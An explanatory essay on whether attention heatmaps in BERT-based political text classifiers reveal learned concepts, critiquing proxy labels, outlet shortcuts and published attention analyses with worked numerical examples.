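# Whether attention weights reveal which concepts a text classifier has learned

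## How a political text classifier uses attention, and what learning a concept means

A political text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a short fixed list, such as left, center or right, or biased or neutral. Developers build one by training a model on many labeled texts, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Researchers use them to sort more articles, speeches and posts than people could read, and a news aggregator could use one to show reports from different political sides next to each other.

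Most current political text classifiers are transformers, neural networks that move information between words through a calculation called attention. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025), Volf and Simko collected the ready-made political-leaning classifiers they could find online, and all were transformers, either BERT or a close relative. Attention produces numbers between 0 and 1, called attention weights, and a common way to explain a classifier is to print the text with the high-weight words in darker colors. Suppose "tax" comes out dark in an article that the classifier labels right-leaning. The picture supports only the first of several steps needed to conclude that the classifier has learned something about economic policy, though a reader will probably draw that conclusion.

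### From text to label

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, the model that most of these classifiers start from. BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word like "tax" is usually one token, while a rare compound is split into several. BERT also adds a classification token, which doesn't stand for any word, to the start of the text. It then gives each token a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT), which combines a vector for the token itself with one for its position in the text.

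These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. In each layer, attention mixes the vectors of different tokens, and then a small network transforms each token's vector separately. After each step, the layer adds the result to the vector that went into that step, so a token keeps some of its earlier content while taking in content from other tokens. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "tax" holds a good deal of information from other tokens as well as the word itself. The vector of the classification token, which started with no content of its own, has become a summary of the text.

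The classifier computes the label from that one summary vector, which Devlin and colleagues call C. It multiplies C by a table of numbers W, which has one row per label, to give each label a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, written softmax(CWᵀ). With three labels, W holds 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers, the only ones a developer adds. The other 110 million or so come from pretraining, in which BERT predicts hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the labeled political texts then adjusts all the numbers together, including those in W. Devlin and colleagues warn that C is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), other tokens and earlier layers also hold useful information that the classification token's final vector discards.

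### The attention formula

For every token, an attention calculation derives three new vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, compared with the keys of all the tokens, determines how much of each token's value goes into the result. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write this for all tokens at once as

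Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key vector.

This example uses an invented text of three tokens, "tax relief now", and ignores the weight the classification token would give to itself. Multiplying the classification token's query with the three keys might give 16, 8 and 0. In the smaller BERT, dₖ is 64, so the formula divides by 8 and leaves raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 11.11. The weights are 0.67 for "tax", 0.24 for "relief" and 0.09 for "now". The classification token then receives 0.67 times the value vector of "tax", plus 0.24 times that of "relief", plus 0.09 times that of "now".

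Without the division by √dₖ, the scores would stay at 16, 8 and 0, and "tax" would take more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that such extreme scores leave training with almost no signal for adjusting the model. The weights always sum to 1, so a word's weight can rise just because the other words' scores fell. The result of the mixing also depends on the value vectors, so a word with a large weight does not always have a large influence.

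Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The layer then joins their outputs and transforms them once more. The smaller BERT has 12 heads per layer and the larger has 16. Vaswani and colleagues examined the attention weights in their translation models and wrote that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", some apparently related to grammar.

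Older classifiers produced only one set of attention weights for each text. A recurrent network processed the text word by word and produced one vector per word, and a single attention layer on top gave each word one weight, so researchers didn't have to choose which weights to visualize. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the debate over attention as explanation mostly concerned these simpler models.

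### From weight tables to a heatmap

For a text of n tokens, each head in each layer produces an n × n table of weights, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. The smaller BERT therefore produces 144 tables for every text, and the larger produces 384. At BERT's usual maximum of 512 tokens, each table has 262,144 entries. The smaller model thus produces nearly 38 million weights when it labels an article of that length, whereas a heatmap over the words shows at most 512 numbers.

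Turning the attention tables into a heatmap takes several decisions. A typical method keeps only the classification token's row in the last layer, averages over the 12 heads, and adds up the weights for the pieces of any word that the tokenizer split, but other methods are equally available. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes some tools that show a single head and others that lay out the heads and layers of the whole model for comparison.

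These decisions can change which word stands out. Suppose a second head in the same layer gives "tax" 0.05, "relief" 0.16 and "now" 0.79. In a picture of only the head from the earlier example, "tax" dominates, but averaging the two heads gives 0.36, 0.20 and 0.44, which makes "now" the darkest word. Both pictures show the weights correctly. The choice of layer raises a different problem. In the twelfth layer, the column for "tax" refers to the vector at that word's position after eleven rounds of mixing. Bastings and Filippova note that attention weights in general describe one moment in the computation, and that the vectors may already contain information from other words by then.

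### Where the labels come from

Developers can't look up the ideology of a text, so they label their training data using something easier to record. Of the 12 political-leaning datasets that Volf and Simko combined, seven took their labels from AllSides, an American company that rates the political bias of news. Two used the known allegiance of the author or podcast, one used the party behind a platform statement, and two consisted of statements that the language model GPT-4 wrote for each label. A classifier trained on these proxy labels can learn whatever predicts them, which may differ from what the developer meant by left and right.

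Party membership is the oldest proxy for ideology, but it can be confounded with whether a party is in government. *Text to ideology or text to party status?* (Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues, 2014) describes a word-count classifier, with no attention, trained to separate Liberal from conservative members of the Canadian Parliament. On the English text of the oral question period from 1997 to 2000, it classified 96.9% of members correctly, compared with 65.5% for always guessing "Liberal". The Liberals were in government at the time, and the words that most strongly indicated a Liberal included "hon" and "member", which ministers use when they answer questions. Those that most strongly indicated a conservative included "why". On the Parliament of 2006 to 2008, when the Conservatives were in government and the Liberals in opposition, the same classifier's accuracy fell to 43.3%, compared with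 55.8% for guessing the larger class. New topics alone would not be expected to push accuracy below the guessing rate, which suggests that the classifier had largely learned to tell government from opposition and was now applying the party labels the wrong way round.

Party labels also hide differences within a party. *The Congressional Classification Challenge Domain Specificity and Partisan Intensity* reports that the party of American legislators is easy to predict from text, but that the resulting scores reveal very little about where members stand within their party. The proxies for ideology used on social media are even rougher. *Practical Guidelines for Ideology Detection Pipelines and Psychosocial Applications* (2022) lists several, each based on a different assumption about behavior, such as that people who follow one party share its ideology or that people who share an outlet's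 articles have the same slant as the outlet.

News datasets usually use an article's outlet as a proxy for its political leaning. In *Multi-view Models for Political Ideology Detection of News Articles*, Kulkarni, Ye and colleagues (2018) gave each article from 59 American news sources the AllSides rating of its source, while conceding that no perfect measure of ideology exists. Labeling by outlet makes it easier to label many articles. The Dutch dataset *DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019) has more than 100,000 articles labeled by publisher, but only 776 labeled by asking readers about the article itself.

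An outlet label can be wrong for an article even when the outlet was rated carefully. Many articles in political outlets aren't about politics. In one dataset that Volf and Simko used, which had 100,000 news articles with outlet labels, a separate classifier for political content marked about two thirds of the articles as non-political. Volf and Simko inspected those articles and agreed in most cases. An outlet's rating can also change. In describing a new review method, AllSides (2026) reports that it changed its rating of The Bulwark, an American opinion site, from Lean Right to Left after six reviewers assessed 15 headlines and 7 articles. The reviewers said that bias varied from article to article. A dataset that used the old rating and one that used the new rating would give the same article opposite labels.

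Expert judgments of individual articles avoid these problems but are much scarcer. Ad Fontes Media, another rating company, has at least three analysts rate each article, one from the left, one from the center and one from the right. AllSides also rates single articles, and these ratings are the best widely available stand-in for ideology in news. They still record raters' impressions of an article. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, used 9,830 articles with AllSides expert labels to estimate how the label shifts with an article's tone toward a topic. A warmer tone toward Donald Trump or the Republican Party was associated with labels further to the right, and a warmer tone toward Barack Obama or the Democratic Party with labels further to the left. The data are observational and a language model scored the tone, so a causal interpretation needs some caution.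 Praise for a party's leader is fair evidence of where an author stands, but it differs from a position on taxes, and a classifier could match many expert labels by tracking the praise alone.

Replacing the experts with a language model doesn't remove the difficulty. In Chatterjee's data, models with no training on the task showed effects two to three times as large as the human raters did. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025) describes a related failure. When a language model was given the name of a news source along with a video title, it reclassified titles with no political content to match the source's ideology.

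All of these labels are based on the left–right scale. Volf and Simko call the scale a simplification because political scientists treat dimensions such as economic policy and authoritarianism separately, and because one text can lean left on one subject and right on another.

### Three claims about one word

The classifier described earlier gives "tax" a high weight and labels the article "right". A reader who sees a heatmap of the article might draw three conclusions, which need very different amounts of evidence.

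The weight claim is that the model gave "tax" a large attention weight, either at a particular head and layer or in a particular average. Anyone can check whether this is true by looking at the weight tables or the heatmap.

The use claim is that the output depended on the word, so the score for "right" would have changed noticeably if "tax" had been removed or replaced. Attention weights alone don't establish this. Attribution methods such as SHAP, LIME and gradients try to measure this dependence directly.

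The stronger concept claim is that the classifier responds to "tax" because it has learned the distinction that readers associate with the word, here a position on economic policy. Even proof that the word changed the output would not establish this, because "tax" could predict the label for several unrelated reasons.

| What "tax" could stand for | Why it would predict "right" in the training data | Where the classifier would then go wrong |
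|---|---|---|
| An economic position | Authors on the right argue more often for lower taxes | Not on the texts below, if it has learned the position well |
| A topic | Right-leaning outlets in the sample write about taxes more often | An argument for higher taxes; a notice about a filing deadline |
| A party's slogan | One party's speakers keep repeating "tax relief" | The same position in other words; an opponent who quotes the slogan to mock it |
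| An outlet's style | One right-rated outlet puts "tax" in headlines where others write "levy" | Articles from outlets that were not in the training data |

The Canadian study contains almost exactly this case. After Hirst and colleagues removed the 500 most frequent words, "taxpayer" was among the words that marked the conservatives, along with "dollar", "millions" and "premiums". They took this to reflect ideology, and they may well be right. But the same classifier's accuracy fell below the guessing rate once the parties swapped government and opposition, and any opposition party has reason to complain about wasted taxpayers' money. The list came from the main features of a word-counting classifier, so the classifier almost certainly used "taxpayer", but it is unclear whether the word stood for ideology or for being in opposition.

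Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. They treat a heatmap as a claim, still to be tested, about which parts of the input mattered most. They apply this to attention too, although some researchers had considered attention interpretable by design. A heatmap that shades "tax" darkly in an article labeled "right" is highly plausible because readers know that the parties disagree about taxes. It would look just as sensible if the classifier had merely recognized the outlet.

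Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judges should have no part in assessing faithfulness. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. There is still no settled way to measure even that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the existing tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results for different tasks and models.

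Even if a heatmap of "tax" were known to be faithful, it would support the claim that the classifier uses the word but add little support to the claim that it has learned a concept. One number per word cannot show whether "tax" counted as a topic or as part of an argument, and it cannot easily show that "tax" matters differently after "cut" than after "raise". Bastings and Filippova, who prefer attribution methods to attention, grant that a set of scores for single words is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

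### What would count as having learned the concept

Here, a classifier has learned a concept if it applies a distinction consistently across different wordings, names, topics and sources, and if its output depends on that distinction. For example, if it has learned economic position, an argument for lower taxes should push the output toward "right" whether the author writes "tax", "levy" or "what the government takes from your paycheck". An argument for higher taxes should push it the other way, even though it uses the word "tax" just as often. Changing the politician's name or the outlet should make little difference, and a factual notice about filing dates shouldn't push the output in either direction. The definition includes the output because a model can carry information about economic positions in its vectors without using it to assign the label.

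High accuracy on held-out articles does not show any of this if those articles come from the same outlets as the training data. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles with AllSides article-level labels from 73 outlets and removed the names of authors and outlets from the text. They trained two versions of BERT and tested both on the same 1,200 articles. When the training data included other articles from the test outlets, BERT got 79.8% right. When it included none, BERT got 36.8% right, less than the 41.7% it would have scored by always giving the most common label. A separate BERT, trained to name the outlet, picked the right one of the 73 for 80% of articles. Only 3.11% of the articles had a label that differed from their outlet's, so a model could label nearly all of them correctly by recognizing the outlet, which was evidently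 easier than recognizing the ideology.

A heatmap of the successful BERT model might have shown reasonable political words. Some of them might have influenced the output because they were typical of a particular newsroom's writing. Testing on unseen outlets exposed this problem by breaking the link between outlet and label, and each of the other readings of "tax" needs a test that does the same for its own link to the label. Warmth toward a politician is among the harder ones to separate out because the expert labels also vary with it. The three Bulwark articles that AllSides gave as examples of left bias all criticized Donald Trump or his administration. A text that attacks Trump and argues for lower taxes would show whether a classifier follows the attitude toward Trump or the position on taxes, provided that the raters had not already let one of these decide the label.

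## Where attention falls in political classifiers

Anyone who has the model can look at where its attention goes, whereas testing it on a text that attacks Trump and argues for lower taxes requires someone to find or write that text. Several research groups have looked at attention in political classifiers, and most report that it falls on words a reader would recognize as political. Their evidence is usually a few example texts or a short list of words, and rarely a count.

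### Pictures of single articles

The most careful comparison by eye is in *POLITICS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a model of the same name for recognizing ideology in many kinds of political text. Liu and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and continued its pretraining on news from 11 American outlets. Part of this training compared articles about the same story, moving the classification-token vectors of articles from the same political side closer together and pushing those from opposite sides apart. In another part, the model predicted hidden words as usual, but Liu and colleagues hid names and emotionally loaded words more often than others. As a baseline, they trained a second RoBERTa on the same news with random hiding and without comparing articles.

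They fine-tuned both models on Hyperpartisan, a benchmark of news articles that they sorted into left, right and not strongly partisan. They picked 20 test articles at random and displayed the last layer's attention from the classification token to every other token, combining all heads. They report that POLITICS captured salient entities, events and sentiments that the comparison model missed in 13 of the 20 articles. In the example they discuss, the captured words are "Ashley Judd" (an American actor), "worst" and "Trump".

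This evidence is stronger than most attention pictures because it uses a random sample and a comparison model, but the count of 13 is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues give no rule for deciding when a map has captured a salient word, and they don't report the results for the other seven articles. If the two models looked equally good on those seven, the score would be 13 to 0, a clear difference. If the comparison model looked better on all seven, the score would be 13 to 7, and chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to POLITICS about 13% of the time.

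The extra hiding of names and loaded words could also explain the maps. A model that has practiced predicting such words a lot may attend to them in any article, whatever it has learned about ideology. Liu and colleagues trained versions of POLITICS with one ingredient left out and scored them with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Leaving out the comparison of articles from opposite sides lowered the score on Hyperpartisan by 16.35 points. Leaving out the extra hiding of names lowered it by 0.05, and leaving out the extra hiding of loaded words raised it by 0.22. The extra hiding, which would most directly draw attention to names and loaded words, therefore had almost no effect on accuracy on this task. Attention maps from these versions might have shown which ingredient produced the highlighting, but the two models in the published comparison differ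 in every ingredient.

Even if POLITICS relies on the highlighted words, those words may have little to do with anyone's political position. *Harvey Mudd College at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (2019) describes a BERT classifier that reached up to 77% accuracy on test articles from the same benchmark. It needed only 100 word pieces from each article, and most of its accuracy came from local patterns in the text. Loaded wording in a short passage is apparently enough to do fairly well, and "worst" near "Trump" would be a good cue of that kind.

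The comparison model's maps, in which the political words did not stand out, are also hard to interpret. They are close to how BERT normally behaves. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examines the classification token's last-layer attention after fine-tuning on a range of general language tasks. The largest share went to the separator token, a marker that BERT adds at the end of a text, for most tasks and to punctuation for the rest. According to *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 falls on the separator, and changing that attention has little effect on the output. If RoBERTa behaves similarly, a map without political words is not evidence that a model has failed to learn about politics. The comparison model still scored 60.59 on Hyperpartisan, against 70.25 for POLITICS.

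The separator also affects how a heatmap looks. Suppose it takes 0.60 of the weight and 400 words share the other 0.40. The average word then gets 0.001, and a word with 0.003 could be the darkest in the article with 0.3% of the attention. Many studies leave out the special tokens and show only the attention between words. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns that this isn't justified if attention to the special tokens affects the model's prediction.

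In *Multi-view Models for Political Ideology Detection of News Articles*, Kulkarni, Ye and colleagues use a recurrent network with attention at two levels. Word weights combine the words into one vector per sentence, and sentence weights combine the sentences into one vector for the article. The paper shows the sentence weights for two articles. In the left-leaning one, the highlighted sentences mention gun control, feminists and transgender people. In the one that the model predicted to be right-leaning, the researchers saw a focus on words like "god" and "religion". They took both as a sign that the model picks up on the content of an article.

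The second article is a column about prayer that recommends a 400-year-old Christian exercise called the examen. Almost every sentence in the printed excerpt mentions prayer, God or the exercise, so a model that weighted sentences at random would also have highlighted religion. The left-leaning example has the same problem, because it is a list of people and groups that Republicans supposedly blame for everything. An article with one political passage among unrelated ones would have been a better test.

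The outlet labels make "god" even harder to interpret, because Kulkarni and colleagues deliberately kept articles on subjects such as health and sports. If right-rated outlets print more columns about prayer, "god" predicts the label without expressing any political position. Baly and colleagues tried to stop their own classifiers from learning this kind of association.

Kulkarni and colleagues also report that the most heavily weighted sentence was at the beginning in about half of the articles. They emphasize the other half as evidence that the model selects sentences by their content. But in an article of 20 sentences, a random choice would land on the first one only 5% of the time, so the model may also have learned to favor openings for their position. That could be sensible in news, where the first lines summarize the story.

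The heatmaps also leave out the websites each article linked to, which the full model used along with the title and text. Kulkarni and colleagues measured an F1 of 69.54 with the title and text alone, and adding the links raised it by about ten points, to 79.67. They had removed each outlet's links to itself, but outlets tend to link to others that share their politics.

### Lists of high-attention words

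A list of the words that receive the most attention for each label draws on more text than a picture of one article, but the list depends on which texts are included. In *A New Korean Text Classification Benchmark for Recognizing the Political Intents*, Kim, Lee and Na (2023) collected 12,000 politics articles from six South Korean newspapers. Five annotators labeled 5,000 of them for political orientation, on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and separately for their attitude to the government. These labels have an advantage over outlet labels because the annotators judged the articles themselves. The resulting classifier, KoPolitic, processes up to 3,072 tokens of an article.

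Kim and colleagues found it impractical to compute attention scores for every token in such long texts, so they split the articles into sentences, chose common sentences that contained the most frequent words, and listed the tokens with high attention in those sentences. The liberal list includes "impeachment", "rejection" and "incompetence". The conservative list includes "war", "fake" and the name of Moon Jae-in, the former president. "President Yoon" appears on the list for articles that strongly support the government.

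Word frequency therefore strongly shaped these lists before attention did. If the classifier relied on an unusual word in a sentence with none of the frequent words, that word could not appear. The frequent words also reflect the news of 2023, the year all the articles date from, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data tend to concentrate on specific events and one government. The sentence they display quotes the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, on the failed impeachment of a minister. "Impeachment" could predict a liberal label in 2023 because a liberal opposition was attacking a conservative government. That association might reverse after a change of government, much as the Canadian classifier's party labels did.

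Kim and colleagues infer that KoPolitic understands who is being criticized, because the minister's name and the Korean word for "toward" also have high weights in the displayed sentence. But the sentence is about criticism of the minister, so a high weight on almost any word in it would fit that reading. They also note that KoPolitic can classify an article as moderate when it contains strong words from both sides, which is better evidence because it concerns the output. However, KoPolitic assigned the correct orientation to only 48.2% of test articles, where guessing among the five roughly equal classes would give about 20%. It often labeled moderate liberal and moderate conservative articles as simply moderate. The list can't show that "impeachment" is specific to the liberal class without the word's attention scores in the other four classes.

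Gode, Bare and colleagues (2023) provide even less evidence in *Understanding Political Polarisation using Language Models*. They predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their Wikipedia pages, using Longformer, a transformer that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. Most tokens in Longformer attend only to their neighbors, but the classification token can attend to the whole text. Gode and colleagues examined this token's attention in the last layer and reported the result for one politician, the Republican senator Ted Stevens. Words such as "public", "federal", "legislature" and "Wisconsin" ranked high, which they had expected in a text about a politician's work. They found it more interesting that "abortion" was in the top 10%.

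On a page that fills the model's 4,096 tokens, the top 10% contains about 410 tokens, so many words would be in that group whatever the model had learned. Nobody can tell whether "abortion" is there because of its politics without seeing the list for other politicians, or for a model that had not been trained on party labels. The presence of "Wisconsin" suggests a possible problem with the data, because Gode and colleagues say they removed place names from the political sections, and Stevens represented Alaska. They also found that a classifier using Longformer's vectors got the party right 69.7% of the time from the sections on a politician's background, such as family and education, compared with 76.9% from the political sections. Much of the information that predicts party is evidently available without any mention of abortion.

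### Counting attention in German party tweets

*Modelling Cultural and Socio-Economic Dimensions of Political Bias in German Tweets* (Anegundi, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) tests the prediction that when a classifier assigns a tweet to the wrong party, its highest attention will often be on a word typical of that party.

Anegundi and colleagues classified tweets on two dimensions that political scientists distinguish, training a German version of BERT for each. The cultural dimension covers questions such as migration, the environment and gender, and the socio-economic one concerns the relative power of markets and the state. The researchers knew of no German dataset with such labels, so they used parties as proxies. The Greens and the AfD, a populist far-right party, represented the two ends of the cultural dimension, and the far-left Die Linke and the market-liberal FDP represented those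 of the socio-economic one. The tweets, about 4,500 for each dimension, came from 35 popular politicians in seven parties and dated from August to December 2017, around a federal election. The models were 92% accurate on the cultural dimension and 86% accurate on the socio-economic one.

These classifiers learned to tell two parties apart, and the parties' most distinctive words suggest that this could be easy without learning the political dimension. The words include campaign hashtags such as "darumgrün" ("that's why green") for the Greens and "traudichdeutschland" (roughly "have courage, Germany") for the AfD. The top words on one FDP list are "cl" and "tl", probably the initials with which the party's leader, Christian Lindner, and his team signed their tweets. Anegundi and colleagues also ran both classifiers on the tweets of all seven parties, and five landed in the culturally open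 and socialist quarter of the chart. That apparently puts the center-right CDU and CSU on the socialist side, as might happen if the classifier had mainly learned to recognize FDP tweets. Anegundi and colleagues caution that a few dozen politicians may not represent their parties.

To decide which words are typical of a party, they gave each word w an importance score for each party c:

WI(c, w) = (α(c, w) − α(ĉ, w)) · f(c, w)

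Here ĉ is the opposing party, f(c, w) is the share of party c's words that are w, and α measures how strongly the word is associated with a party. The paper uses two versions of α. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more common the word is in the party's tweets than in all the tweets. TF-IDF multiplies a word's frequency by a factor that is larger when fewer texts contain the word.

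In an invented example, "Klimaschutz" ("climate protection") makes up 0.4% of the words in Green tweets and 0.05% of those in AfD tweets. It is eight times as common in Green tweets, so with base-2 logarithms the two PMI values differ by 3 (2³ = 8). Its importance is 3 × 0.004 = 0.012 for the Greens and −3 × 0.0005 = −0.0015 for the AfD. Anegundi and colleagues call a word "confusing" if it is more important for the opposing party than for the party that wrote the tweet. "Klimaschutz" is therefore confusing in an AfD tweet, with a score of 0.012 − (−0.0015) = 0.0135.

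Now suppose that "mehr" ("more") makes up 1.5% of Green words and 1% of AfD words. Its PMI values differ by only 0.585, but its confusion score is 0.585 × (0.015 + 0.01) = 0.0146, which is higher than the score of "Klimaschutz". Multiplying by frequency prevents very rare words from getting high scores, but it can also give high scores to everyday words that one party uses slightly more. This seems to have happened in practice. In the TF-IDF version, the ten examples of commonly confused words for the cultural dimension include the German words for "time", "instead", "always" and "why", as well as "FDP", "Merkel" and "Berlin", and none of the ten names a cultural issue.

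To measure attention for the test, Anegundi and colleagues summed the weights of each word's pieces and averaged them over all 12 heads in all 12 layers. This avoids having to choose a head or layer, but it mixes weights from heads with very different roles. *What Does BERT Look At?* identified nine heads in the English BERT that put more than half of their attention on the token just before or just after the current one, a pattern more related to word order than to politics. If the German model has similar heads, they count as much in the average as any others.

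Anegundi and colleagues then compared how often a confusing word received the highest attention in misclassified and correctly classified tweets. They varied how many of the confusing words they considered, starting with the most confusing. They also compared the two groups without using attention, by counting how many tweets contained at least a given percentage of confusing words. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the pattern was more common among misclassified tweets.

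| Dimension and word measure | Gap in tweets with many confusing words | Gap in tweets where a confusing word gets the highest attention | Where the attention pattern failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural, TF-IDF | 10.6 | 19.3 | When they considered only the most confusing words, up to about the top 30% |
| Cultural, PMI | 11.6 | 12.7 | No failure reported |
| Socio-economic, TF-IDF | 1.3, within a limited range | 0.5 (2% against 1.5%) | When they considered fewer than the top 25% |
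| Socio-economic, PMI | 5.3, within a limited range | 2 | When they considered more than the top 55% |

The cultural results fit the prediction, but the socio-economic ones barely do. Anegundi and colleagues suggest that the parties in the second pair use more similar language, perhaps because they take different positions on the same topics, so single words are less likely to mislead the classifier. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. In their abstract, they call shared vocabulary combined with high attention "a reliable empirical predictor of misclassification", which is too strong for the socio-economic dimension. The exception in the first row is also a problem for the prediction, because the words most typical of the other party should mislead the classifier most.

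Even the cultural gaps could arise without attention playing any special role, because misclassified tweets contain more confusing words. If a misclassified tweet has four confusing words out of ten and a correctly classified tweet has two, a word picked at random will be confusing 40% of the time in the first and 20% of the time in the second. That gap of 20 percentage points is about as large as the biggest one in the table.

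The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. When the thresholds are evenly spaced, the average gap in the share of tweets that reach them is about the same as the gap in the average share of confusing words. On the cultural dimension, blind picking would therefore give gaps of around 10.6 points with TF-IDF and 11.6 with PMI, compared with observed gaps of 19.3 and 12.7. So attention may contribute to the TF-IDF gap, but blind picking would account for almost all of the PMI gap. The estimate is rough partly because the attention test sometimes considered only some of the confusing words. A proper baseline would repeat the count with attention weights shuffled among the words of each tweet.

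The number of errors may also be small. Anegundi and colleagues set aside a tenth of the tweets for testing, or about 450 per dimension. If the error analysis used only those, 92% accuracy on the cultural dimension leaves about 36 misclassified tweets, and 19.3% of 36 is about seven. The socio-economic dimension would have about 63 errors, and 2% of 63 is about one.

### Balancing the two parties

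In the same study, Anegundi and colleagues ran a small test of class balance. For each dimension, they trained the model on half of the training data, once with the original proportions of the two parties and once with equal numbers. The original imbalance was mild. The Greens had 47.33% of the tweets on the cultural dimension, and Die Linke had 43.82% on the socio-economic one.

Balancing raised accuracy on the cultural dimension from 0.889 to 0.897 and lowered it on the socio-economic one from 0.845 to 0.837. With about 450 test tweets, each change amounts to about four tweets, too few to show that balancing helped or hurt. The F1 scores for individual parties changed slightly more. The score for Die Linke, the smaller class on its dimension, rose from 0.825 to 0.841, while the FDP's fell from 0.861 to 0.833. Removing FDP tweets from the training data could plausibly explain these changes,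 though they also reflect only a small number of tweets.

Anegundi and colleagues report only accuracy and F1 for this test. They did not compare attention before and after balancing, so the test does not show whether balancing shifts attention toward more meaningful words. There is some reason to doubt that it would. They also balanced the classes before training their main classifiers, whose attention they analyzed. Even with equal numbers of Green and AfD tweets, "darumgrün" still appears almost entirely in Green tweets and "traudichdeutschland" in AfD tweets, so the hashtags distinguish the parties as well as before.

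### Finding leads about errors

Attention weights can still suggest why a classifier makes mistakes. The German results suggest that the classifier may be more likely to mistake an AfD tweet for a Green one when the tweet uses Green vocabulary, perhaps to attack it, as with the mocked slogan in the earlier "tax" example. To test this, a researcher could compare how often the classifier mislabels AfD tweets that criticize "Klimaschutz" with how often it mislabels AfD tweets on the same subject that use other words.

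*A Weakly-Supervised Attention-based Visualization Tool for Assessing Political Affiliation* (Rajamohan, Romanella and Ramesh, 2019) describes a tool that helps an expert correct the labels of Twitter users whom an automated process has marked as liberal or conservative. The tool uses only the users' descriptions of themselves. It plots users with similar descriptions close together and displays the attention weight of each word. Hashtags received high weights, as Rajamohan and colleagues had expected, but so did some words they hadn't expected. They concluded that they needed to clean the text more thoroughly so that the model would not give weight to spurious tokens. The display also made it obvious when the vocabulary was too small, because placeholders for unknown words appeared in the descriptions.

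Whether the weights are faithful matters less for this purpose. If an odd token turns out to have no influence, the developer has wasted a few minutes cleaning it up. Rajamohan and colleagues say that words with high weights contribute more to the classification, but did not test this. In a preliminary trial, an expert using the best kind of plot found five deliberately mislabeled users in an average of 2.2 minutes. The researchers compared different plots, not the tool with and without its attention display, so it is unclear how much the attention weights helped.

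Reading the misclassified texts can provide similar leads without any attention weights. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026) trained BERT to predict the party of Austrian members of parliament and tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. The model identified the party of 88.6% of speakers correctly after they averaged its predictions over each person's speeches and excluded the 10% of members with the fewest speeches. They then used its mistakes as starting points for research. One misclassified Social Democrat, Ulrike Simma, had run for the Greens in the previous election. Her speeches may well have resembled those of her former party, in which case the error reflects a real feature of her language.

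Sulollari and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a simpler classifier that only counted words. It assigned a Social Democrat's speeches to right-wing parties when the speeches mentioned "immigration", even if the speaker was in favor of it. The classifier was responding to the topic rather than the speaker's position, which the researchers found by comparing the wrong label with what the speaker had argued. A heatmap that highlighted "immigration" would have looked plausible and could easily have hidden the mistake.

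## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence

The way attention is calculated gives several reasons to doubt that a word shaded dark in an attention heatmap, such as "immigration", pushed the classifier toward its label. These reasons hold for any transformer, so although most of the evidence comes from BERT processing ordinary English text, it also applies to political classifiers built on BERT.

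### A large weight on a short vector

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its vector as well as its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

One measure of token j's contribution is the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, xⱼ is the vector of token j when it enters the layer, and f(xⱼ) is the transformed vector that the head adds. This length equals the weight multiplied by the length of f(xⱼ).

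In this invented example, a head combines three tokens:

| Token | Weight | Length of transformed vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "policy" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| "immigration" | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| full stop | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

A heatmap of the weights would shade the full stop darkest, although it contributes the least. It would also shade "policy" and "immigration" equally, although one contributes five times as much as the other.

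Kobayashi and colleagues measured both quantities in the smaller BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. On average, the standard deviation of the vector lengths within a head was 22% of their mean. But in one head of the second layer, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with equal weights could differ thirteenfold in their contributions.

The weights were most misleading for the separator at the end of a text. The rank correlation between its weight and its vector length was −0.69, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. Heads that gave the separator a lot of weight thus tended to give it a short vector, and the two largely canceled out. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops, at −0.25, and only −0.06 for ordinary words. We therefore can't infer from a large weight on "immigration" whether its vector is short or long.

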